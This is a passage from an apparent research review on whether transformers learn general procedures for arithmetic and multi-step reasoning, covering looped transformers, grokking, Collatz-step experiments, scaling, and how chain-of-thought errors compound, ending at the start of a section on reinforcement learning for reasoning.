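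### Repeating the same layers

A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers several times. It can run more steps on a longer problem without extra parameters, which provides the loop that RASP-L lacks. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* gives short programs for parity, copying and addition that work when repeated once per input symbol. In its experiments, looped models that adjusted the number of repetitions to the problem generalized to longer inputs than standard models did.

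In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to chains of facts. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model has to retrieve John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. In a standard transformer, the early layers may store the second fact, where the later layers that need it cannot access it. A looped model can retrieve it on the next pass.

In one study, researchers trained small models on invented facts and kept 5% of those facts out of all two-step training questions. Standard transformers never learned to combine the withheld facts, even with as many layers as the looped models applied in total by reusing theirs. They often found the intermediate entity but could not take the second step from it. The looped models learned to combine the withheld facts, but only after long training. They first memorized the training examples, then answered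 new two-step questions about facts they had seen in other two-step questions, and much later answered those about the withheld facts.

Kohli and colleagues trained models on chains of up to 12 steps. The models could not solve longer chains with the number of loops used in training. With more loops at test time, a model trained with six loops solved chains of up to 14 steps, and one trained with eight solved chains of up to 19. In a related run, the model needed over 1.3 million updates to learn chains of up to four steps, but few more to learn chains of up to 19. It probably spent most of its training learning a step it could reuse.

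### How the loops carry a chain forward

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined the internal workings of two looped designs, one from *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* and one from Kohli and colleagues. They trained three-layer models on chains of up to 11 steps, in which a starting entity is followed by relations such as "spouse" or "employer".

The first design keeps the current entity at the position where the model gives its answer. On each loop, attention moves to the next relation in the list and the model updates the entity. The second design moves the entity along the list, so that each relation's position receives the result of the previous step and computes the next one. Both patterns continued past the trained length. Replacing the entity partway through a chain often changed the later results to match the replacement, so the models use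 these intermediate values.

The models also track whether a value is ready for use. In the first design, a relation's internal state changes after the model applies it. When Liang and colleagues gave an unused relation the state of a used one, the model skipped it, and accuracy at step 14 fell to 9.4%. Adding one fixed vector to that state restored accuracy to the normal level of 93.8%. In the second design, the researchers could still read an older entity state correctly 96.9% of the time, but the model could hardly use it for the next step.

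These states deteriorate in longer chains. On inputs of length 30, the first design got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. Transplanting the current state from a matching input of length 20 raised this to 83.6%, so the longer input had damaged the state. Neither design reliably recovers from an error, so the risk of a wrong answer grows with every step. Both designs fail to meet the strict definition of a general procedure.

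### Why extra loops stop helping

More loops can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In Kohli and colleagues' models, the correct entity's lead over its strongest competitor first grew with each loop and then shrank. Training with a varying number of loops slowed this decline but did not prevent it.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, explain a similar effect for a simplified model that decides which points in a network are connected. Each loop triples the distance over which the model can follow links. If K training loops are too few to reach the most distant points, training weakens the signal that separates connected from unconnected points, because that signal still contains errors. Let q be the fraction of the signal that remains after K loops. After T loops, the fraction is

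q^m, where m = (3ᵀ − 1) / (3ᴷ − 1)

With K = 3 and q = 0.99, about 75% remains after six loops, 43% after seven and 8% after eight. The model eventually outputs connections that do not exist. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a model with three loops on chains of four points. It solved chains of 16 points perfectly with six loops but failed with fewer or more. Training with more loops widens the range of loop counts that work. The proof covers a model without softmax or MLPs, so it supports the general explanation but does not show where a full transformer will fail.

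### Right answers without the intended steps

A looped model that succeeds on longer chains may not compute every intermediate value. Liang and colleagues tested this with a task that repeatedly multiplies a number by a given factor, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by M. If M is 50 and the next factor is 10, the values 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so a model with access to that factor in advance doesn't have to distinguish them. With M = 50, the first design extended to longer chains even though the researchers could only weakly recover the early intermediate values.

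When M is prime, multiplying different values by the same factor keeps them different unless the factor is a multiple of M, so this shortcut disappears. The first design then extended to longer inputs for M = 11 but failed for 19 and 29, while the second failed for every prime tested. The intermediate values were much easier to recover in the successful M = 11 case. Success on longer inputs is therefore stronger evidence that a model uses the intended procedure when every intermediate value affects the answer.

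## Whether larger models and longer training produce general procedures

General-purpose language models have improved largely through scale rather than through reversed digits, position labels or looped layers. Scale can mean more training steps, more parameters, or larger and more varied datasets. Any of these might cause consolidation, in which a general procedure replaces a heuristic ensemble, but most experiments change only one or two of them.

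### Longer training and addition on a circle

The best evidence that longer training can produce general procedures is grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fit its training data. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113, so that 90 + 50 gives 27. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of these right but failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

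The researchers then worked out the network's method from its weights. The network represents each number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). It adds the angles of the two numbers with the trigonometric identities for the cosine and sine of a sum.

The logit of each possible answer c is then roughly a weighted sum of five waves:

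logit(c) ≈ sum over k of αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

All five waves peak at the right answer, but they score the other answers differently. For 90 + 50, the wave with k = 14 gives the right answer, 27, a score of 1 and gives 35 a score of 0.998, which are almost equal. If all five waves have equal weight, 27 scores 5 in total and 35 only about 1.4.

This is the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for pretrained models. They could not isolate the trigonometric identities in GPT-J, but Nanda and colleagues could in the small network. Nanda and colleagues found products such as cos(wa) cos(wb) in the MLP's output, in nearly the predicted proportions, and these explained over 90% of the variance. As further evidence, removing any one of the five waves from the logits sharply increased the loss, while keeping only those five waves reduced it by 70%.

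Accuracy jumped suddenly, but the rotation circuit formed slowly. For the first 1,400 passes, the network mostly memorized. Over the next 8,000, it relied increasingly on the five waves, although its loss on unseen pairs barely changed. That loss dropped only when the memorized answers disappeared from the network. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because the rotation circuit needs smaller weights than a memorized table. Without weight decay or some other regularization, their networks did not grok. A flat accuracy curve can therefore hide progress, and a circuit could have still been forming during the failed attempt to make GPT-3 grok multiplication.

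In the experiment, longer training replaced memorized answers, not a heuristic ensemble, with a compact procedure. The experiment also cannot show length generalization, because the network has one token for each number from 0 to 112, and the 12,769 pairs of these numbers are all the sums it can be given. The waves fit only this modulus because each completes a whole number of cycles over 113 steps. Addition modulo 127 would require different waves and new training.

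Networks also grok multiplication modulo a prime. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the network does this by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. A network can learn one exponent for each number in a small finite set, but those exponents give it no way to handle the columns and carries of four-digit multiplication, where small transformers stall. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), grokking on modular addition became weaker as the number of summands rose from two to five.

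### Late generalization for comparisons but not for chains

Tasks built from facts do allow out-of-distribution tests. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts about 2,000 entities and on two-step conclusions, which combine two facts. A real-world equivalent would be combining "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" to get the birth year of Barack's wife. The models saw every fact individually, but the researchers kept 5% of the facts out of all two-step training examples, much as Kohli and colleagues later did with looped models.

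After 14,000 steps, the model had fitted its training data but got at most 9% of the unseen conclusions right, even when they came from ordinary facts. After about 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all the unseen conclusions from ordinary facts right. It scored zero on conclusions from the withheld facts, even after 2 million steps.

In a second task, the model had to determine which of two entities had the higher value of an attribute, such as age. 10% of the facts never occurred in a training comparison. The model again generalized late, but this time it also handled the withheld facts.

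Wang and colleagues traced the difference to where the network stores its facts. In the two-step task, the lower layers look up Barack's wife and the upper layers look up Michelle's birth year. Standard transformer layers do not share parameters, so the upper layers need their own copy of every fact used in the second step. Training does not favor copying a fact that is never used there. For the withheld facts, the correct intermediate entity did appear in the middle layers, so the failure occurred at the second lookup. In the comparison task, the lower layers look up both facts in parallel and the upper layers only compare the two values, so one copy is enough. Sharing parameters across layers improved performance on the withheld chains, which supports this account.

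The two-step model had therefore learned a procedure, but it worked only on facts the model had stored twice. More training would probably not create the missing second copies, because they would not reduce the training loss.

The same experiments help separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its composition. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network abandons memorization because a general circuit has less to store. With 40,000 facts and 7.2 two-step examples for each ordinary fact, memorizing everything would take about 314,000 entries, while a general circuit that stores every fact twice would take at most 80,000. More two-step examples per fact increase this advantage, and generalization came sooner. At 18 examples per fact, the model reached 96.7% on unseen conclusions from ordinary facts before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding entities while keeping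 the number of examples per fact constant made no qualitative difference. Larger models converged in fewer steps but still failed on the withheld facts.

### Learning one loop length at a time

Training can also stop partway between separate rules and a general procedure. In the Collatz sequence, n/2 follows an even number n and (3n + 1)/2 follows an odd one. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained small transformers to take many of these steps at once. Starting from an odd number, the model has to apply the odd rule until the result is even, and then halve until the result is odd. From 7, three upward steps give 11, 17 and 26, and one halving gives 13. With u upward steps and h halvings, the answer is

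((3/2)^u × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^h

The model writes this answer directly, so it has to infer both loop lengths from the digits of n. The last binary digits of n determine both lengths. For example, the number of upward steps equals the number of 1s at the right-hand end, so 7, which is 111 in binary, takes three upward steps.

Charton and Narayanan trained one model for each number base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples with n up to a trillion. Final accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. But accuracy climbed through the same levels in every base, because the models learned pairs of loop lengths in the same order.

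| Accuracy | Pairs learned since the level above (upward steps, halvings) |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | (1, 1) |
| 37.5% | (2, 1) |
| 56.25% | (1, 2) and (3, 1) |
| 71.9% | (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) |

Each pair makes up 1/2^(u + h) of all inputs, so pairs with a smaller u + h are more common, and the models learned those first. When the researchers grouped inputs finely enough by their binary endings, each model got either more than 95% or less than 1% of the inputs in each group right.

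The errors were just as regular. From 13, one upward step gives 20 and two halvings then give 5, but a model that has learned only a single halving answers 10. In odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were the right answer multiplied by a power of two, because the model had applied the longest run of halvings it had learned for that number of upward steps.

Charton and Narayanan conclude that the models learn deep mathematical properties of the problem and do not rely on shortcuts. The calculation within each learned pair supports this conclusion, because it works for numbers up to a trillion and the models saw only a tiny fraction of them. The repetition is less general. A model that had learned to halve until the result is odd would not stop after one or three halvings. Even the base-32 model failed on every input with more than nine upward steps, although by the stated frequencies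 its training data contained nearly 600,000 such examples, including almost 300 with more than 20 upward steps.

So the models learned a collection of calculations, each with its own fixed loop lengths, and the collection grew during training. This is more structured than a heuristic ensemble, but it is not a general loop. The architecture may be partly responsible, since a four-layer encoder and a one-layer decoder have little room to run a long loop step by step. The evidence comes only from the models' answers, so they may have a circuit that handles the different lengths in some other way.

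### When the delay disappears

A long delay before generalization may simply reflect a lack of data. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers on a single Collatz step, defined as n/2 for even n and 3n + 1 for odd n. In bases 6 and 8, every model fitted its training numbers within 1,500 training steps. When the training set had enough different numbers, accuracy on unseen numbers rose at about the same time. With too few, accuracy on unseen numbers rose slowly over tens of thousands of steps or stayed below 90%.

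The number of training examples needed depended on how far carries travel. When computing 3n + 1 in base b, a digit d with an incoming carry c produces an outgoing carry of ⌊(3d + c)/b⌋, where c can be 0, 1 or 2. In base 6, the digit 5 produces a carry of 2 whatever the incoming carry is. In base 8, it produces 1 if there is no incoming carry and 2 if there is, so a carry can affect digits several places away. Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that bases where carries can't spread this way would need fewer examples. Reaching 90% accuracy took about 400 training numbers in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8.

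Just below the threshold, models in bases 8 and 16 made more errors when a longer chain of digits could pass a carry along. Similarly, Mistral and Gemma handle nearby carries better than cascading ones when they add. In the Collatz task, more data removed nearly all of these errors. But the test numbers came from the same range as the training numbers, up to 200,000, so the models may have learned a method that works only for chains short enough to fit in that range.

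As in modular addition, the model formed useful structure before its accuracy reflected it. Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained a model for a long time on 1,000 numbers, froze the half that reads the input, and trained a new output half on 1,000 examples. The new half reached 96% accuracy, compared with 27% when the input half was untrained and 37% for a complete model trained from scratch. A probe for the last digit of the input would not have detected this progress, because it works perfectly even on an untrained network.

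### More parameters and more varied data

The same study varied the number of parameters. Larger models needed fewer training numbers to reach 90%, though base 8 remained much harder than base 6 at every size. The two figures in each cell come from two training runs.

| Parameters | Numbers needed in base 6 | Numbers needed in base 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8 million | 762 and 740 | 6,433 and 6,565 |
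| 11.1 million | 417 and 402 | 5,934 and 6,523 |
| 44.2 million | 381 and 360 | 3,711 and 4,334 |

A larger model can thus make better use of the same data. Whether it also combines what it has learned in new ways is the question behind the most favourable result on scale, by Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They trained plain multilayer perceptrons, without attention, on families of artificial tasks. Each family has a set of modules, which are matrices of numbers, and a task blends a few of them:

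output = Ω ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + …) x)

Here x is the input, Θ₁ is the first module, and z₁ is its weight in the task, which is zero for modules the task does not use. ReLU turns negative values into zero, and Ω is a matrix that all tasks share. The network receives x and a description of the task and must predict the output. Because the number of possible combinations of modules grows exponentially with the number of modules per task, training can cover only a small fraction of the possible tasks.

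Performance on held-out blends improved with more training tasks and, given enough data, with more neurons and layers, even though a larger network could have memorized more. With 16 modules and three per task, the predictions explained at least 95% of the variance in the outputs for all six ways of describing a task, including one that only gives examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can handle every blend if its size grows in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorizing every blend takes exponentially more capacity.

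These results depend on what the training tasks cover. Every module has to occur in training, and the modules must not divide into groups that never occur together. If A appears only with B, and C only with D, the network has no evidence about how A combines with C. SCAN's "jump" split and the withheld facts in Wang and colleagues' experiments violate a similar requirement, because the new element is never combined with anything else in training. The comparison task shows that a network can sometimes succeed anyway, provided it retrieves such elements in the same way as those it has seen in combination.

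The artificial tasks also differ from long sums in that their modules act in parallel, so no module needs another's result, whereas a column in a sum may need the carry from the previous column. The task family also fixes the maximum number of modules per task, so the test never required combining more than that. The result is strong evidence that scale can help with new combinations, but it doesn't show whether scale helps with deeper chains or longer inputs.

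Older experiments on language, which predate current models, were less encouraging. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that, on a benchmark for translating questions into formal queries, more training data kept helping but compositional generalization remained difficult at every training set size. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) summarizes work by Qiu and colleagues (2022) on similar tasks. Accuracy on new combinations stayed flat or fell as fine-tuned models got larger, but rose with model size when the models learned from examples in the prompt. The smaller fine-tuned models still scored higher than the larger prompted ones.

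### Arithmetic circuits at different sizes

The studies above train networks from scratch on one kind of task. Naganna and colleagues repeated the analysis of heuristic neurons on pretrained Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found the same qualitative trends in all three. Nikankin and colleagues' ablations also worked in Llama3-70B. Heuristic neurons therefore matter for short sums in models with about 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and they also mattered throughout the later training of Pythia-6.9B. Transformers trained only on addition learned the digits in the same order whether they had 10 million or 100 million parameters.

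Baeumel and colleagues found their digit-position groups in a wide range of models and take this as evidence of a structured process that goes beyond heuristics. A general procedure could use these groups, but finding them when a model computes short sums does not show that the model can reuse them for additional digits.

A brief search found no study that repeats such an analysis on language models released in 2025 or 2026, so the best-documented circuits come from older models than the ones Bie and colleagues tested on long sums.

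### Where accuracy fails relative to the training range

If a new model adds 20-digit numbers more accurately than its predecessor, it may have learned a general procedure, or it may have a larger heuristic ensemble built from training data that contains more long numbers. Researchers cannot tell which from accuracy at 20 digits, but they can from the length at which accuracy breaks down, provided they know the longest numbers in the training data. Outsiders do not know this for commercial models. A general procedure should keep working well past the longest training numbers, whereas an ensemble should fail close to that length, however large the model is, unless longer numbers are added to the training data.

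The failure point needs a careful definition, because an imperfect general procedure also gets long sums wrong. For example, if the error rate per digit were constant, reducing it from 2.7% to 0.5% would raise accuracy on 20-digit sums from 58% to 90% without any change of method. Comparing the error rate per digit just inside and just outside the training range is therefore more informative. The rate should stay roughly constant for a general procedure but rise sharply outside the range for a heuristic ensemble.

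Nogueira and colleagues' T5 experiments come closest to this test because they varied model size with known training lengths. When trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, the largest model failed at 20 digits as completely as one with a thirteenth of its parameters. When models were trained on up to 50 digits, more parameters seem to have helped at 60, but not consistently, and only at ten digits beyond the training length.

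In the long Collatz step, the relevant length is the number of repetitions, and even the best models failed well inside the range that training covered. That is hard to reconcile with their having learned a general loop. Failure at the edge of the range is more ambiguous. Shintani's small models failed there partly because some positions were untrained, which could make a network fail even if its arithmetic was otherwise sound. Success far beyond the range is more informative, because an ensemble of heuristics has no rules for numbers of that length.

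## What writing out the steps changes

Writing out the steps could let a model without rules for long numbers calculate with them by handling only a few digits at a time. Each token the model writes in a chain of thought becomes part of its input, so the model can read back an intermediate value instead of keeping it in its internal state.

### One product, written two ways

When a model answers 7 × 649 = 4,543 directly, the outer digits are again easy, but the 5 and the 4 in the middle depend on carries that aren't written in the text. If the second factor had 20 digits, the model would have to work out more carries with the same number of layers.

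A model that writes out the steps can start from the right.

| Digits | Carry in | Calculation | Digit to write | Carry out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 and 9 | 0 | 63 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 and 4 | 6 | 28 + 6 = 34 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 and 6 | 3 | 42 + 3 = 45 | 5 | 4 |
| None left | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Each row needs at most two digits and a carry that the model can read from the row above. When one factor has a single digit, the carry never exceeds 8, so there are at most 900 combinations of two digits and a carry, however long the other factor is, and no total exceeds 89. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristic ensembles that cover numbers of this size. A model could therefore follow a general procedure in its written steps while using heuristics to compute each result, such as 28 + 6 = 34.

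Writing more text also gives the model more computation, because it runs through all its layers again for every token. *Generalizing Reasoning Problems to Longer Lengths* (Xiao and Liu, 2025) explains that earlier work proved a neural network can learn any function computable in polynomial time if its training data include enough intermediate steps. But those proofs cover only problems no longer than the ones in training. On longer problems, the model still has to get every row right and pick the right digits for the next one.

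### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each step wrong with probability e, independently of the other steps, and never recovers from a mistake. Its accuracy over n steps is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, it has an 82% chance of completing 20 steps without an error and a 37% chance of completing 100. Multiplying two 10-digit numbers takes 100 digit products, so even a model this reliable would usually fail.

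Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. They solve it for H, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

For a success rate of 50%, H is 69 steps at a per-step error rate of 1% and 693 steps at 0.1%. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% hardly changes the score on a test of single steps, but it can make the feasible task ten times as long.

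Dziri and colleagues prove two related propositions. The first concerns many independent uses of a function whose results are then combined, as when a long number is multiplied by each digit of another. The second concerns a function applied repeatedly to its own output, as when a carry passes along a row. In the informal statements of both, they write that the probability of a wrong answer "decreases" exponentially with the number of steps, but in their formulas it increases.

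The proposition on repeated use allows for some recovery. Let sₙ be the probability that the value after n steps is right, and let c be the highest probability that a step turns a wrong value into the right one. Then

sₙ ≤ (1 − e − c) sₙ₋₁ + c

As n grows, this upper limit on accuracy approaches c / (c + e). Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than e, because in their tasks a wrong intermediate value rarely leads to the right one by chance. A model that checks its work might recover far more often. If every step has exactly the probability c of repairing an earlier mistake, an error rate of 1% gives these accuracies:

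| Chance of recovery per step | After 20 steps | After 100 steps | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 82% | 37% | 0% |
| 1% | 83% | 57% | 50% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The argument that long chains must fail is therefore much weaker for models that can find and correct their mistakes.

### When one error leads to another

The formula also assumes a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word, added its number to a running total, and reported the new total without writing out its reasoning.

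The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. To produce this result, a constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn. First-turn accuracy is a poor estimate of that rate because the total starts at 0 and the model only has to look up a number. But accuracy on single turns also kept falling later in the run.

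To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of wrong totals. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, although models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, even in the largest models. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

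Errors are therefore not independent. But self-conditioning begins only after a first mistake, so it cannot explain why error-free runs become rare. It matters more for tasks in which a model could still recover from a mistake.

Qwen3 models that reason at length before each answer did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier total was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those totals. Removing the history also reduced self-conditioning in models without this reasoning. Reading back earlier results can therefore cause new errors when those results are wrong.

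Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could process in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, could not handle more than six. Among models that reasoned first, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If their error rates were constant, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540.

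These models date from 2025. Their scores do not measure length generalization, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data. As Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, the task also does not require 2,176 steps in sequence, because a sum can be computed in any order.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses on puzzles above a certain size. Sinha and colleagues challenge this paper, arguing that the models failed at execution rather than reasoning, since they followed a correct plan for many steps first. Their results on running totals show that execution alone can fail in this way, but not that it caused the failures on the puzzles.

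### Random slips and faulty rules

Accuracy can fall like 0.99ⁿ because of either random slips or a consistent error. If a model makes no random slips but always gets one of the 100 digit pairs wrong, its accuracy on a calculation with n randomly chosen pairs is also 0.99ⁿ.

When a model repeats the same problem, random slips should occur at different steps, while a faulty rule should cause an error at the same step each time. A model with one faulty rule should also solve problems of any length that avoid the pair affected by that rule. Majority voting over repeated attempts is another test. Independent slips lead to many different wrong answers, so the right answer can be the most common even when most attempts fail. In preliminary tests by Sinha and colleagues, majority voting only slightly increased the number of steps models could complete, which is weak evidence against purely random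 slips.

Errors that cluster on certain inputs do not prove that a model uses a heuristic ensemble. A person who believed that 7 × 8 is 54 would make such errors while following long multiplication correctly. A heuristic ensemble should produce more specific errors, such as answers to 28 + 6 that are wrong by exactly 10. Writing out the steps should remove the cluster of errors that Baeumel and colleagues found at column sums of 9, if the model writes down each carry before it needs it.

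### Showing the model which digits come next

A model that makes no mistakes within a step can still fail by choosing the wrong digits for that step. Xiao and Liu propose a condition under which the written text always determines the choice. They call a format (n, r)-consistent if at most n windows, each r symbols long, determine each symbol of the next step. One window must be centred on that symbol's position, and the same windows must lead to the same symbol in problems of any length.

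Ordinary written addition does not meet this condition. Let "c" stand for a carry of 1. After the units column, the text for 123 + 567 is

123+567= c0

The next digit replaces the "c" and should be 9, because 2 + 6 + 1 = 9. The windows "123", "567" and " c0" contain everything needed to compute it. But all three also occur in

12342+45678= c0

Here the next digit should be 2, because 4 + 7 + 1 = 12. A model that relied on these windows would have to give two different answers to the same input.

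Xiao and Liu remove the conflict with a second line of tags:

```
123+567= c0
 I   J   K
```

The tags I and J mark the digits to add, and K marks where the result goes. In the longer problem, I and J are under the 4 and the 7 instead, so the windows differ. Tagged addition is (3, 3)-consistent.

The researchers trained transformers on individual steps from sums of up to 7 digits. Models trained with tags scored 100% on sums of up to 20 digits, while those trained without them failed beyond the trained length. Multiplication used 11 lines of digits and tags, and a model trained on factors of up to 5 digits scored 100% on factors of up to 10 digits. Arithmetic modulo 7 needed no tags, because the symbols to combine next are always close together, as in (3+2).

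An earlier version of the theory also centers on distance. Xiao and Liu (2024), in *A Theory for Length Generalization in Learning to Reason*, note that when an addition problem is written on one line, the digits that belong to the same column move further apart as the numbers get longer. Writing one number above the other keeps those digits together, and this format also gave 100% accuracy up to 20 digits.

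The tagged and untagged addition models in the 2025 experiments differed in architecture as well as format. The tagged model had six layers, half of which let each position attend only to its immediate neighbours. The untagged model had three layers and no such restriction. The architecture may therefore explain part of the difference in their results.

Xiao and Liu prove that for any (n, r)-consistent format, some transformer gives the right next step at every length, but they don't prove that training will find it. Their models made mistakes on still longer problems. (n, r)-consistency is sufficient but not necessary, so a format without it may still work. GPT-3's failure on longer multiplication problems after scratchpad training would fit the theory if the scratchpads did not make clear which digits came next, but nobody seems to have checked this.

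The designer supplies the tags, as with position labels in direct addition, and Xiao and Liu had to work them out separately for each task.

### A mirage in a small world of letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) conclude that written reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data. They trained models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In each problem, the model must apply a chain of operations and write the intermediate string before the answer.

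Two operations can form four chains of two steps. When the test chains matched those in training, every written solution was entirely correct. When the researchers trained the models on three chains and tested them on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice, only 0.01% of the solutions were entirely correct. The models always wrote the right string after the first step but almost never reached the right answer. They seem to have continued with the operation that had followed that step in training.

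Models can also write wrong steps and still give the right answer. The two operations give the same result in either order, so APPLE becomes CCYRN both ways. Models that had seen only one order wrote the intermediate string for that order even when the problem asked for the other. On those problems, all their intermediate steps were wrong, though all their final answers were right.

After training only on four-letter strings, the models also failed on strings of three and five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make four. Models trained on only one number of steps could not handle a different number.

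The first version of the paper drew criticism for its small model. Goedecke objected in a blog post to drawing conclusions about large models from one with about 600,000 parameters. A commenter in the forum thread *is chain of thought reasoning of llms a mirage* raised the same doubt, noting that the model had four layers and vectors of only 32 numbers. The expanded version partly answers this objection by reporting similar trends in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and in fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B.

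The narrow training data are a more serious problem than the size of the models. A model trained on only one chain doesn't need to use the names of the operations, and training only on four-letter strings provides no evidence that length can vary. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, networks learned to combine modules only when training covered enough combinations. Three chains made from two operations cover very few. Zhao, Tan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on about 0.015% of the unseen cases quickly repaired the failure on new chains, so the models had evidently already learned most of what they needed.

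The paper supports its view with a theorem that limits the error on test cases:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

Here B is the largest possible error on a single case, and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 to 1. When every test problem is longer than every training problem, the distributions do not overlap and Δ is 1. The limit is then at least 2B, but no error can exceed B, so the theorem allows any result on longer problems, including perfect accuracy. The experiments do show that written steps fail to extend to longer problems when nothing in training favors learning the procedure separately from the examples.

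### Broad problems and deep ones

Whether written steps help also depends on the structure of the task. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) compares models that write a proof before answering with models that answer directly. Its dataset, PITA, contains over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which the models must judge true or false. The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

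Tong and colleagues divided the statements into four groups that differ in depth and breadth. Depth is the number of different states that a proof passes through, including dead ends. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size. Two groups are broad and relatively shallow. The other two are narrow, and one of them is also very deep. This deep group consists of variations on the pigeonhole principle, which states that if pigeons outnumber holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons.

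The researchers fine-tuned models from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on proofs up to the median length of each group, then tested them on statements with longer proofs. Models that wrote proofs generally did better on the broad groups, especially the larger models, but direct answers were better on the narrow groups, by as much as 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model on the pigeonhole statements.

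Compounding mistakes in the proofs are only part of the explanation. The models that wrote proofs made fewer false positive and false negative errors overall, but on deep problems they often kept writing without reaching a verdict. Models that answer directly avoid this risk, and because there are only two possible answers, they can score well from surface cues without finding a proof. Their higher scores are therefore weak evidence that they had learned a better procedure.

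To study the trade-off in a simpler setting, Tong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on B separate chains of D symbols each. Given two symbols, the model had to decide whether one leads to the other. The researchers trained it on pairs up to a fixed distance apart and tested it on more distant ones. The accuracy of models that answered directly fell roughly in proportion to 1/B². Models that first listed all the symbols in a chain kept their high accuracy.

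The advantage reversed on longer chains. For models that answered directly, the longest chain they could learn grew in proportion to the model's width, which is the length of its internal vectors. For models that wrote out the chain, it grew only in proportion to the square root of the width. Doubling the chain's length therefore required twice the width for a direct answer and four times the width with written steps. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the length of the written list, which makes the symbol that determines the answer harder to pick out. This resembles the dilution of attention in long sums. They do not claim that the list's length explains the unfinished proofs in the larger models.

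All the training proofs were fixed and came from the same search program, so the models had no chance to find shorter proofs or learn when to stop. Reinforcement learning might allow both.

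## Whether reinforcement learning for reasoning builds general procedures

Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct final answers reached through a long chain of thought. For each problem x, the model writes several attempts y of its own instead of imitating fixed solutions. A program called a verifier then assigns each attempt a reward:

r(x, y) = 1 if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

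Training adjusts the parameters to raise the average reward. In this basic form, nothing checks the steps in between.

Common reinforcement learning methods compare a model's attempts at the same problem, then make those that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and one that solves it 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance. Reasoning training therefore depends on what a model can already do occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether it creates new combinations of skills or only makes existing ones more reliable.

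### One attempt and 128 attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. The paper compares models before and after reasoning training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The mathematics experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

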